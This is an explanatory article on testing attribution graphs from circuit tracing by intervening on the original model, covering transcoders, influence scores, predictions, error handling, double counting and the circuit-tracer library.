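# Testing attribution-graph claims by intervening on the original model

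## What an attribution graph claims and why it must be tested

An attribution graph is a diagram of the intermediate steps a language model takes to produce one output for one prompt. Its nodes stand for pieces of information active inside the model, such as the idea of Texas, and its arrows show how strongly one piece raises or lowers the activity of another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing*. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

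An attribution graph describes a simplified copy of the model. On the prompt being studied, the copy gives exactly the same output as the original, but it may reach that output by different steps. Researchers test whether the steps match by changing something inside the original model and measuring the effect.

### The transformer underneath

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a score called a logit for every token that might come next. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the token. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position, the residual stream, which starts as a learned vector for the token (its embedding). Each layer reads the residual stream and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey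 of the field, write the two halves of layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream that enters the layer. Because the layers only add, the final vector is the embedding plus everything the layers have written, and it makes sense to ask how much of a logit came from where.

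The attention half moves information between positions. It computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determine how much each position takes from each earlier one, and then copies information across through a linear map. If the pattern is held fixed, this step is linear, so doubling the input doubles the output. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) half works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, or neuron, and multiplies by a second matrix. A normalization step rescales the residual stream before a layer uses it.

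### Features and transcoders

The neurons of an MLP would be the obvious nodes for a graph. Unfortunately most of them respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. So researchers train a second network to do the MLP's job with more legible parts. This network is a transcoder. It takes the MLP's input $h$ and predicts the MLP's output, which Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write as

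$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{y} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. Training pushes most entries to zero on any given input, and the few nonzero entries often correspond to concepts a person can name. Researchers choose a feature's name by looking at the texts on which it is most active, so the name is an interpretation and can be wrong. Each feature has an encoder vector, which is the direction it reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it writes.

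Ameisen and colleagues used a variant, the cross-layer transcoder or CLT, whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell)$$

and the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

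JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the true MLP output $y^\ell$, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features. The cross-layer design can shorten chains of features because a CLT can represent a concept once, while a per-layer transcoder may repeat it as near-identical features across layers. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

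### A copy that fits one prompt

Replacing all the MLP outputs with the CLT's reconstructions produces a replacement model, which is an imperfect copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model. With the largest, the replacement model's top next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, after they removed the easy cases where the original was more than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of the smallest Qwen-3 model, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters. These figures don't show a trend because they come from different models and different sets of prompts.

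To study a single prompt, researchers first run the original model on it and record the attention patterns, the normalization factors, and the difference between each true MLP output and its reconstruction. They then correct the copy by holding the attention patterns and normalization factors at their recorded values and adding the differences back in at each layer and token position. The result, called the local replacement model, matches the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt, and its only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold on each feature.

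### Reading the graph

The attribution graph is a drawing of the local replacement model at work. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the output logits and the error nodes. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

In words, the edge is the source's activation times the linear weight from source to target. To get that linear weight for two features, follow everything the source writes, at every layer before the target reads, through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns, and measure how much of it lies along the target's encoder vector:

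$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

Here $J$ is the linear map that carries a write from the source's token position to the target's (up to transposes, whose placement varies between papers). An edge counts only direct effects. An effect that reaches the target through another feature is counted in that feature's edges.

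The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, the number that JumpReLU compares with the threshold. If a source has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a target, the edge between them is 2. If the target's other inputs add 1, its pre-activation is 3, and with a threshold of 1.5 the target is active at 3. Removing the source lowers the pre-activation to 1, below the threshold, so the target switches off. Such edges make a graph testable because each one implies a consequence for the target when the source changes.

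Many of the interesting effects pass through several features, and for these Ameisen and colleagues compute influence, the summed strength of all paths from one node to another. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled edges. If $A$ now denotes the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence matrix is

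$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

The $k$th power of $A$ gives the total strength of the paths with $k$ edges. If a Dallas feature supplied 0.4 of the input to a Texas feature, and the Texas feature supplied 0.5 of the input to an Austin feature, the path through Texas would have strength 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A direct edge of 0.1 from Dallas to Austin would bring the total influence to 0.3. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so an influence score gives the size of an expected effect but not its direction, which the signed edges show.

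Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Researchers usually keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output. With default settings, this cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behavior. The pruned graph still contains many near-duplicates. In a prompt about a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, and all three had positive edges to the same later nodes. Researchers can combine such features into a supernode and treat it as a single step. They group features by hand because no automatic method covered all the cases they needed.

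Error nodes hold the part of each MLP output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing an influence back to its source stops at an error node. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled request to write malware, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. One measure of this problem is the replacement score, the share of input-to-output influence that runs entirely through features. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open-source library for training CLTs, reports scores of about 0.8 on two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The graph also treats attention as fixed, so it shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. A later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this work, introduces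 a way to decompose attention too.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Why an exact match proves so little

The local replacement model matches the original exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence for the graph. If a transcoder were so poor that none of its features ever activated, its reconstructions would be zero and the error terms would equal the full MLP outputs. The local replacement model would still reproduce the original exactly, even though the graph would contain no features.

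Even a transcoder with small errors may compute its outputs differently from the original model, because many different computations produce the same output on a given input. A model could name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas by working out that the state is Texas, or by having memorized that Dallas goes with Austin. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a CLT with zero reconstruction error on its training data might have learned a different function from the original, one that gives different outputs on unfamiliar inputs. Forcing the CLT to match every layer's output and training it on varied text make this less likely but don't rule it out.

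They compare this to a Taylor approximation, which replaces a complicated function with a simpler one that agrees with it at a chosen point. For example, the line $6x-9$ approximates $x^2$ around $x=3$, where both equal 9. At $x=3.1$ the line gives 9.6 and the true value is 9.61, but at $x=6$ the line gives 27 and the true value is 36. The prompt corresponds to the chosen point, and changing an activation corresponds to moving away from it.

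The local replacement model guarantees, if anything, less than the first-order Taylor line. The Taylor line has the right slope by definition, so it is nearly right for small steps. The local replacement model is guaranteed to match only the value at the point. Its error terms are constants that correct the output there, but they don't make the transcoder respond to a small change as the MLP would. Similarly, the line $2x+3$ has the correct value of 9 at $x=3$ but is wrong as soon as $x$ changes.

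The blog post *One Nonlinearity Left* uses a toy calculation to show how a graph's predictions can worsen with distance from an intervention. In an artificial CLT with 8 layers and 96 features per layer, each feature's incoming edges summed to its pre-activation to within rounding error. The post then reversed one feature in layer 1 and compared the changes the graph implied with the changes that occurred. Their cosine similarity (1 means identical directions) was 0.997 one layer later and 0.483 six layers later. The toy has no original model, so this discrepancy arose within the CLT itself and is separate from the question of whether a real model works the same way.

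### Intervention as the test

If the two models respond to changes in the same way, that could show a shared mechanism, or at least make one more likely. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the responses match. To test a graph, a researcher runs the original model on the same prompt, alters the activation of a chosen feature or supernode, and checks whether later features and the output change as the graph implies.

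An intervention can alter features in several ways. Ablation sets a feature to zero, which removes its contribution. Steering multiplies the feature's original value by some other factor. For example, Hanna and Ameisen raised some features to five times their usual activation. A factor of −1 would reverse a feature's effect. Substitution suppresses the features for one concept and activates those for another.

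In the standard example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew for this prompt, a Dallas supernode promotes a Texas supernode, and features for the word "capital" separately promote a supernode for saying a capital. Both routes lead to features for saying "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from Dallas to the answer.

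If the graph is right about the original model, suppressing the Dallas features should weaken the Texas and Austin features while leaving the features for saying a capital roughly unchanged. Both parts of this prediction need checking, because a change that simply disrupted the model would probably weaken everything. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and supernodes before measuring any effects, so they could not redraw the groups to suit the outcome. The researcher chooses how strongly to suppress the Dallas features and across how many layers, runs the model, and compares the activations and output with those of the untouched run. A similar change to unrelated features serves as a control.

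To substitute another state for Texas, the researcher first needs features for that state. A second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, supplies features for California. Back on the Dallas prompt, the researcher suppresses the Texas features, activates the California features, and checks the model's answer. If the answer passes through a step that represents the state, it should change from Austin to Sacramento. If it stays at Austin, the Texas step is in doubt but not yet refuted, because the change might have been too weak, or the shortcut from Dallas might have been enough to produce the answer by itself.

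## Turning a graph into predictions that can fail

Before changing anything in the model, a researcher should write down what the graph implies will happen. A usable prediction specifies which features to change and at which token position, which quantities should rise or fall, and which should stay roughly the same. "The Texas features matter" is too vague to test. A more useful prediction is that suppressing the Texas features at the word Dallas lowers the logit for Austin and leaves the features for saying a capital near their original activation, since either part could turn out to be false.

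The test has to run in the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to an image generator, explains that an ablation in the local replacement model agrees with the graph by definition, because the graph came from that model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that if the replacement model misrepresents the original's computation, it will tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original's output. A wrong graph can still get a vague prediction right by luck, so specific predictions make a better test.

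### Four kinds of claim

Most claims researchers draw from a graph are of four kinds, and each needs a different experiment. Here A and B are features or supernodes.

| Claim | Change to make | What should move | What should not move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A matters for the output | Ablate A | The output | No prediction |
| A directly affects B | Change A while holding the features between A and B at their original values | B | Features that receive no edge from A |
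| A affects the output through B | Change A, then repeat the change while holding B at its original value | B and the output, in the first run | The output, in the second run |
| Two paths run in parallel | Suppress a step on one path | Later steps on that path, and the output | Steps on the other path |

The claim that A matters for the output is the easiest to test and the least informative, because a changed output doesn't show which route the effect took. The test can also miss a feature that the model uses, since another route, like the shortcut from Dallas, may be enough to produce the output by itself. Ameisen and colleagues therefore think a mechanism can be worth finding even if removing it doesn't change the output.

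A feature's label is a poor guide to whether the feature matters. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that responded to the word "green" and promoted green-related tokens. Both were active when the model answered a question about the color of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature connected mainly to later features for hexadecimal color codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

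*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, proposes a stricter standard, under which graphs should predict the effects of interventions better than descriptions of the individual features do. Anthropic ran a small comparison of this kind. The researchers collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features, where only one feature in each group changed the model's answer, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ordering would average 0.5. Given only the texts that most activated each feature, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the later features that each candidate connects to improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the tokens each candidate promotes improved it to 0.355. The improvement was modest, the set was small and hand-picked, and the connections were averages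 over many texts rather than edges from a graph of the prompt. Still, the result suggests deriving predictions from connections wherever possible.

**A directly affects B.** The prediction for this claim is the edge itself. If attention patterns stay frozen, the prediction is nearly guaranteed to come true, so confirming it provides little evidence about the original model.

**A affects the output through B.** Testing this claim takes two runs, because suppressing A could lower both B and the output even if A affected each of them separately. Hanna and Ameisen faced this problem with the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model continues with "an" and then "accountant". In their graph, accountant features promote features for saying "a" or "an", which promote the word "an". But the accountant features might instead have raised the logit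 for "an" directly.

To test whether the effect was direct, the researchers changed the accountant features again while freezing all the model's other features. A purely direct effect would have remained, but the effect became much weaker, and boosting the accountant features now hurt the model's choice of article as often as it helped. The direct route therefore can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't quite establish the route in the graph, though, because freezing every other feature blocks all the indirect routes at once. Freezing only the "a/an" features would test that route more specifically.

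A feature can also affect the output both directly and through later features. Lindsey and colleagues studied a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to supply the year 1995. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active, as it would be for 36 + 1959. Suppressing it had a weak direct effect on the prediction, but its indirect effect, through later features for the sum, was strong enough to change the year. A researcher who tested only the direct edge would have concluded that the feature hardly mattered.

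**Two paths run in parallel.** On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer research model gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. The graph showed one path from the words "plays" and "sport" that promoted sports in general, and another from "Michael Jordan" that promoted basketball. If the paths are separate, ablating either one should lower the basketball logit but have little effect on the other path. Ameisen and colleagues found that each ablation had a large effect on the logit and a comparatively small effect on the other path's supernode. Because a small effect isn't zero, it helps to decide beforehand how large an effect on the other path would count against the claim.

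### Why an edge is not a forecast

Suppose feature A has activation 10 and a weight of 0.5 into feature B. A contributes 5 to B and another 3 comes from elsewhere, so B's activation is 8. Feature C's activation is 0.5 times B's plus 2, which is 6. The graph has an edge of 5 from A to B and an edge of 4 from B to C.

By linear arithmetic, removing A lowers B to 3 and C to 0.5 × 3 + 2 = 3.5, a drop of 2.5 in C. But if B has a threshold of 4, an input of 3 is too low, so B switches off and C falls to 2, a drop of 4.

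| Value of A | B, linear | B, with threshold | C, linear | C, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (original) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 (halved) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| 0 (ablated) | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 2 |
| −10 (reversed) | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Halving A keeps B above its threshold, so the linear forecast is exact. It stays exact until A falls to 2, where B switches off and C drops abruptly from about 4 to 2. Lowering A further has no effect. The linear forecast therefore underestimates the effect of an ablation and overestimates the effect of a reversal. An edge weight correctly measures how much A contributes to B on this prompt, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect of a large change.

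Rerunning the local replacement model without A would apply the threshold and give C = 2, which is correct for that model. But the original model has no such threshold, and its MLPs may respond differently to the missing input, so C might end up at 2, 3.5 or some other value. It is safer to predict that B and C will both fall than to predict by how much.

With the same numbers, we can test whether A acts on C through B by removing A while holding B at 8. If the whole effect passes through B, C should stay at 6. If C drops to 5, A also contributes 1 to C by a route that bypasses B.

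### Getting the direction right

Because influence scores are unsigned, they can be large even when the expected effect is zero. Suppose a source feature is the only input to two intermediate features. One of them adds 4 to a target and the other subtracts 4. The target also gets 2 from elsewhere, so its value is 2. The absolute values of the target's inputs sum to 10, and 8 of that comes through the source, so the source has an influence of 0.8. But removing the source leaves the target at 2, because its two effects cancel.

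In the attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 push the model toward outputting "9" and also trigger later features that use the 9 as an intermediate result. The signed edges therefore support the prediction that suppressing the 4 + 5 features will lower the logit for 9 by the first route and the logit for 27 by the second. Predicting only that suppression will "change the output" would miss these two separate effects.

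The sign of an indirect effect is the product of the signs along its path, so two negative edges make a positive effect. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in a prompt asking for the opposite of "small", where features for English quotation marks seem to suppress other features that suppress the English word "large". Along that path, removing the quotation features should make "large" less likely. If several paths have different signs, the researcher has to add up their signed strengths, and the sum may be too close to zero to support a prediction.

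Grouping features into a supernode can hide the same problem. If half of the features promote a target and the other half inhibit it, it is unclear whether suppressing the whole group should raise or lower the target. Ameisen and colleagues therefore generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes.

Some measures of agreement ignore the sign by design. *DifFRACT* compares the absolute values of the influence between two features and the measured effect. On such a measure, a feature that inhibits its target counts as a success even if the graph showed it exciting the target.

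### What to record

The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) returns the new logits and the new activations of all the transcoder features after an intervention. Because researchers could pick any of these values as the result after seeing them, they should decide which ones count before they intervene.

Researchers usually report a later feature's activation as a fraction of its original value. In the example above, C falls from 6 to 2, or to 33%. This is the only common measure that shows where along a path a prediction failed. If the Texas feature falls and the "say Austin" feature doesn't, the prediction failed somewhere between them. For a supernode, researchers usually report the total activation, which can stay constant while some members rise and others fall. The fraction is also undefined for a feature that was originally inactive. Because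 the transcoder defines the feature, a drop shows only that the residual stream changed along a direction the transcoder reads. It doesn't show whether the original model uses that direction.

The target token's logit or probability shows whether the intervention affected the answer. Logits suit graphs better because edges add up to logits. Probabilities are easier to understand, but the same change in logits can move them by very different amounts. With only two candidate tokens, reducing the target's logit advantage from 10 to 7 lowers its probability from 99.995% to 99.91%, while reducing it from 1 to −2 lowers its probability from 73% to 12%. A lower logit means little if every other logit fell by the same amount, because the probabilities then don't change. Comparing the target's logit with that of a specific alternative token avoids this problem.

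The result of a test also depends on which alternatives the target is compared with. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried to redirect the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model from one painter's first name to another's. On average, at its best point in the continuation, the target name led the other painters' names by 3.45 logits, but it appeared in only 18.9% of the continuations. The margin compared the target only with the other names in the set, and the model could write something else.

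To measure the change in the whole output distribution, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p_i$ is the original probability of token $i$ and $q_i$ its probability after the intervention,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence between the output distributions before and after an intervention is zero only if nothing changed, so it detects effects even on tokens that nobody chose to track. But it doesn't show which tokens became more likely. Hanna and colleagues replaced Texas with California in a version of the Dallas prompt, and Austin's probability fell from 0.441 to 0.087 while Sacramento's rose to 0.303. Austin's term in the sum is 0.441 × log(0.441/0.087), or about 0.72 with natural logarithms. That term would be just as large if the lost probability had gone to nonsense tokens. A large divergence is therefore weak support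 for a claim about Texas, and a list of the top tokens before and after is much more informative.

Sampled text shows whether an effect is large enough for a reader to notice. When Hanna and colleagues suppressed Spanish features while the Gemma-2 model was continuing a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan, the model continued it in English. A next-token probability would have given only weak evidence of this change. But a real effect can be too small to change the sampled word, and a single sample may be a fluke. In their work on rhyming poems, Lindsey and colleagues estimated the probabilities of final words from 500 samples per experiment.

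They regard effects on the model's actual output as the most important validation, since outputs are simple to interpret and don't depend on the transcoder. That seems right for testing whether the features matter at all, but to test a claim that A works through B, the researcher also needs to measure B's activation.

### Fixing the prediction before measuring

Suppose a graph predicts that the activation of a ten-feature supernode will fall after an intervention, but five features rise and five fall for reasons unrelated to the graph. If a researcher then removes the five that rose from the group, the remaining features match the prediction. Relabeling can also make a failed prediction look successful. If suppressing a "Texas" group changes the answer to a city in Oklahoma, a researcher could rename the group "southern states" and count the result as a success.

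Labels sometimes need correcting. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found such errors by plotting the features' activity over all pairs of two-digit numbers. This kind of correction is harmless because it rests on evidence separate from the intervention. If the intervention's result prompts the correction, the new label needs a new intervention to test it.

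Lindsey and colleagues say they fixed their labels and supernodes first. They also tried to run the validation experiments only after picking the case studies. These safeguards help, but readers have to take them on trust, and they don't cover every choice. In the companion methods paper, Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers for an intervention and reported the one with the largest effect. This makes the reported effects look larger than they would if the range had been chosen in advance.

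Birardi and Paulo named features by explicit rules instead of judgment, so nobody could adjust a name to suit an intervention. On the Dallas prompt alone, one feature seemed to detect the word "is". Across five other prompts it was active on various small words just before "capital", so under the rules it counted as a feature for saying "capital". They still had a good deal of freedom in choosing interventions. For each pair of US states, they tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features, searched for a better strength when the default failed, and counted the pair as a success if any combination worked. This happened for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, but the default of changing all three groups was the winning choice in only 15% of pairs. Their random controls got the same kind of search, so the comparison with chance is fair, but we shouldn't expect a single intervention fixed in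 advance to succeed 72.8% of the time.

Hanna and Ameisen show how a clear definition can prevent an unsupported claim that a model is planning. Their definition requires an internal representation of a future word to cause the model both to produce that word and to write a context that suits it. They steered models toward a new rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words leading up to it changed as well. To test whether the new wording suited the new rhyme better, the researchers removed the last word and steered the models toward that rhyme again. The models produced it about as often after the old wording as after the new, so the result met only the first condition.

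## Writing a feature change into the original model

The Texas feature exists only in the transcoder, so a researcher can't switch it off directly in the original model. But the feature's decoder vector is a direction in the same space as the MLP's output, so the researcher can calculate what the feature contributes to that output and change that contribution in the original model.

### The steps for one feature

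Take a Texas feature in a per-layer transcoder at layer $\ell$, active at the token "Dallas". To change it, a researcher would:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record the input and output of the MLP at layer $\ell$.
2. Apply the transcoder's encoder to the recorded input to get the feature's activation $a$ at "Dallas".
3. Choose a new value $a'$, such as 0 for an ablation.
4. Multiply the difference $a' - a$ by the feature's decoder vector $d$.
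5. Run the original model again and add the result to the MLP output at layer $\ell$ and the token "Dallas".

If $y$ is the original MLP output at that layer and token, the new output is

$$y_{\text{new}} = y + (a' - a)\,d$$

A layer adds its MLP output to the residual stream, so adding a vector to the residual stream just after the MLP has the same effect as adding it to the MLP output. This doesn't hold if the model normalizes the MLP output first, in which case the change has to be made at the exact point whose values the transcoder predicts. After the last edited layer, the original model's MLPs compute the effects of the change, and the transcoder only measures them.

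The edit doesn't alter the feature's activation as the encoder measures it, because the encoder reads the residual stream before the MLP runs and the edit is applied after the MLP. A researcher who ablates the feature and then applies the encoder at the same layer will get the old activation back, even though the ablation worked. The researcher can tell whether the change had an effect by checking later features and the output.

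Adding the encoder vector instead would be a different experiment, because it pushes the residual stream toward whatever activates the feature, and the MLP may also respond to that push in other ways. Ameisen and colleagues added encoder vectors in a separate check of mechanistic faithfulness. They consider changes to earlier features more realistic, because the replacement model is most sensitive to the encoder directions.

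### Keeping the reconstruction error

The MLP output is $y = \hat{y} + e$, where $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's reconstruction and $e$ is its error. Adding only the difference between the edited and original reconstructions to $y$ changes $\hat{y}$ and leaves $e$ alone. Replacing $y$ with the edited reconstruction would also delete $e$, a second change unrelated to Texas.

Suppose the MLP output has two numbers, (3.0, 1.0), and the reconstruction is (2.5, 0.4), so the error is (0.5, 0.6). The Texas feature has activation 4 and decoder vector (0.5, 0), so it contributes (2.0, 0) to the reconstruction.

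| New value of the feature | Output after adding the difference | Output after substituting the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (unchanged) | (3.0, 1.0) | (2.5, 0.4) |
| 0 (ablated) | (1.0, 1.0) | (0.5, 0.4) |
| −4 (reversed) | (−1.0, 1.0) | (−1.5, 0.4) |

With substitution, the output changes even when the feature doesn't. The second number also drops from 1.0 to 0.4 in every row, although the Texas feature never writes to it. If the model's answer then changed, nobody could tell whether the missing Texas contribution or the missing error caused the change.

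Real transcoders have large reconstruction errors. The cross-layer transcoders that *CLT-Forge* describes for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explain about 75% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Replacing those outputs with the reconstructions would discard the remaining quarter, and the errors compound when a researcher does this at many layers.

The first row of the table can serve as a quick test of any intervention code. Setting a feature to the value it already has should leave the logits unchanged, apart from rounding error. If they change by more than that, the code is changing something besides the feature.

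If the transcoder captured only some of the model's information about Texas, keeping the error leaves the rest in $e$ after the ablation. A weak effect may therefore mean that the edit removed too little.

### One place to write or many

A feature in a per-layer transcoder has one decoder vector, so there is one place to write. A cross-layer feature has one for each layer it writes to, which makes 16 for a layer-1 feature in a 16-layer model. With $d^{\,\ell_s\to\ell}$ for the vector that a feature at layer $\ell_s$ writes to layer $\ell$, the change becomes

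$$y^{\ell}_{\text{new}} = y^{\ell} + (a' - a)\,d^{\,\ell_s\to\ell}$$

at each layer $\ell$ where the researcher intervenes.

Changing the write at only one layer usually isn't enough, because an edge in the graph adds up the effects of a feature's writes at several layers. Suppose a layer-1 feature has an edge of 5 to a layer-4 feature, and its writes at layers 1, 2 and 3 contribute 2, 2 and 1. Removing only the layer-2 write takes away 2 of the 5, so the target would fall by less than the graph implies, even if the graph were right.

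Per-layer transcoders avoid this complication, but the graphs they produce are moderately worse. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by several research groups, compared the two designs on GPT-2. CLTs generally captured more of the computation for a given number of active features, even when both designs had roughly the same number of parameters, but the per-layer transcoders weren't dramatically worse.

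### Double counting

If you ablate a cross-layer feature by subtracting its write at each layer as the original model runs, you can remove the same effect twice.

Suppose a feature writes 1.0 at layer 2 and 0.8 at layer 3, both along the same direction. In the original model, the layer-3 MLP writes its 0.8 only because it reads the 1.0 from layer 2, so subtracting 1.0 at layer 2 is enough to stop layer 3 from writing anything. If the researcher also subtracts 0.8 at layer 3, that layer's contribution falls from 0.8 to −0.8, a drop of 1.6, which is twice the intended change.

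| Procedure | Write at layer 2 | Write at layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Subtract at layer 2 only, model runs freely | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract at both layers, model runs freely | 0 | −0.8 |
| Calculate both edited outputs beforehand and hold them fixed | 0 | 0 |

The apparent ablation therefore reversed the write at layer 3, and the excess grows with depth. If layer 4 writes 0.8 times whatever layer 3 writes, its original write is 0.64. After subtractions at all three layers, layer 4 receives −0.8 from layer 3 and writes −0.64. Subtracting its original 0.64 brings it to −1.28, so the procedure has removed three times layer 4's original contribution.

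Such chains are likely. In many models, including the 18-layer research model, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and the normalization step then shrinks older information relative to newer information. To keep information usable, the model has to amplify it repeatedly. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT can represent all this amplification with one feature. That feature's later writes would then be, at least partly, the original model's responses to the feature's earlier writes.

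Subtracting only at the first layer isn't a general solution either. If an earlier part of the model causes both writes separately, layer 3 would still write its 0.8 after the change at layer 2, and the second subtraction would be necessary. If half of the 0.8 depended on layer 2, subtracting at both layers would remove 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. The CLT doesn't show which case applies, because it is trained only to match each layer's output.

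Constrained patching avoids the problem by calculating the edited outputs once, from the original run, and fixing the MLP outputs at those values. Layer 3 then gets 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, whatever caused the 0.8. However, this also prevents other effects of the change from developing within the edited layers.

Per-layer transcoders still carry some risk of double counting. When they repeat a concept in consecutive layers, the first feature may cause the second, so subtracting the recorded contributions of both would count the same effect twice, as with a CLT. The researcher can avoid this by recomputing each feature's activation as the run reaches it. If ablating the first feature has already brought the second to zero, the researcher subtracts nothing for the second.

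### Adding a feature that was not active

To activate a California feature on the Dallas prompt, the researcher uses the same formula with $a = 0$ and so adds $a'd$. The researcher can't choose $a'$ with a steering factor, because any multiple of zero is zero. The value must instead come from a prompt on which the feature is active or from the feature's typical activation over many texts.

Hanna and colleagues set their California features to 10 times their value on the Oakland prompt, so a feature with activation 3 there would be set to 30 on the Dallas prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also often used values well above a feature's typical activation. Values this large may stop the model from working normally, and that risk depends on the strength of the change, not on how the researcher writes it in.

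The new feature also needs a token position. The California features belong at "Dallas", because the Texas features are active there and later positions collect information about the state from there. Suppose attention patterns stay fixed, and an attention head at the last token gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.4 and "containing" a weight of 0.02. A vector added at "containing" then arrives through that head 20 times weaker than the same vector added at "Dallas", so the test could fail because of the choice of token even if the graph is right. When two prompts have different lengths, the researcher should match positions by their role in the sentence instead of by their number.

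### Changing a group together

Researchers usually change a whole supernode at once, because each feature may carry only a fraction of the relevant information. If six similar features each add 1 to a target, ablating one leaves the target with 5 of its 6 units of input. Someone who tested the features singly might conclude that none of them mattered. Since decoding is linear, the change for a group at one layer and token is just the sum of the individual changes:

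$$y_{\text{new}} = y + \sum_i (a'_i - a_i)\,d_i$$

The acronym prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group shows that the number of features in a supernode can affect how much an intervention changes the output. The supernode for saying a word starting with "D" had six features, while the one for "A" as the second letter had one. Reversing the single "A" feature barely changed the logit for the correct answer, "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues had to set the feature to −5 times its original value to see an effect. The number of features was only part of the reason, because the "A" feature also acted on the answer indirectly, through features for saying "DA".

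Features in the same group can read at different layers. In a graph that Hanna and colleagues published for the Dallas prompt, the Texas supernode has six features at "Dallas", spread from layer 4 to layer 20. An intervention that stopped at layer 15 would miss every feature above that layer. For their test, they chose layers 16 to 21 so that all the features they changed could have an effect.

### The choices in circuit-tracer

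The circuit-tracer library does the decoder arithmetic automatically. It bundles the original model and its transcoders in an object called, somewhat misleadingly, `ReplacementModel`. The user supplies a prompt and a list of changes, each specifying the layer, the token position, and the feature's index and new value.

```python
changes = [(8, 3, 3829, 5.0)]
new_logits, new_activations = model.feature_intervention(prompt, changes)
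```

This sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5.0 at position 3. To change a supernode, the user lists all its members. *CLT-Forge* provides an interface where users can define a cluster of features and intervene on it as a unit, and circuit-tracer computes the effects.

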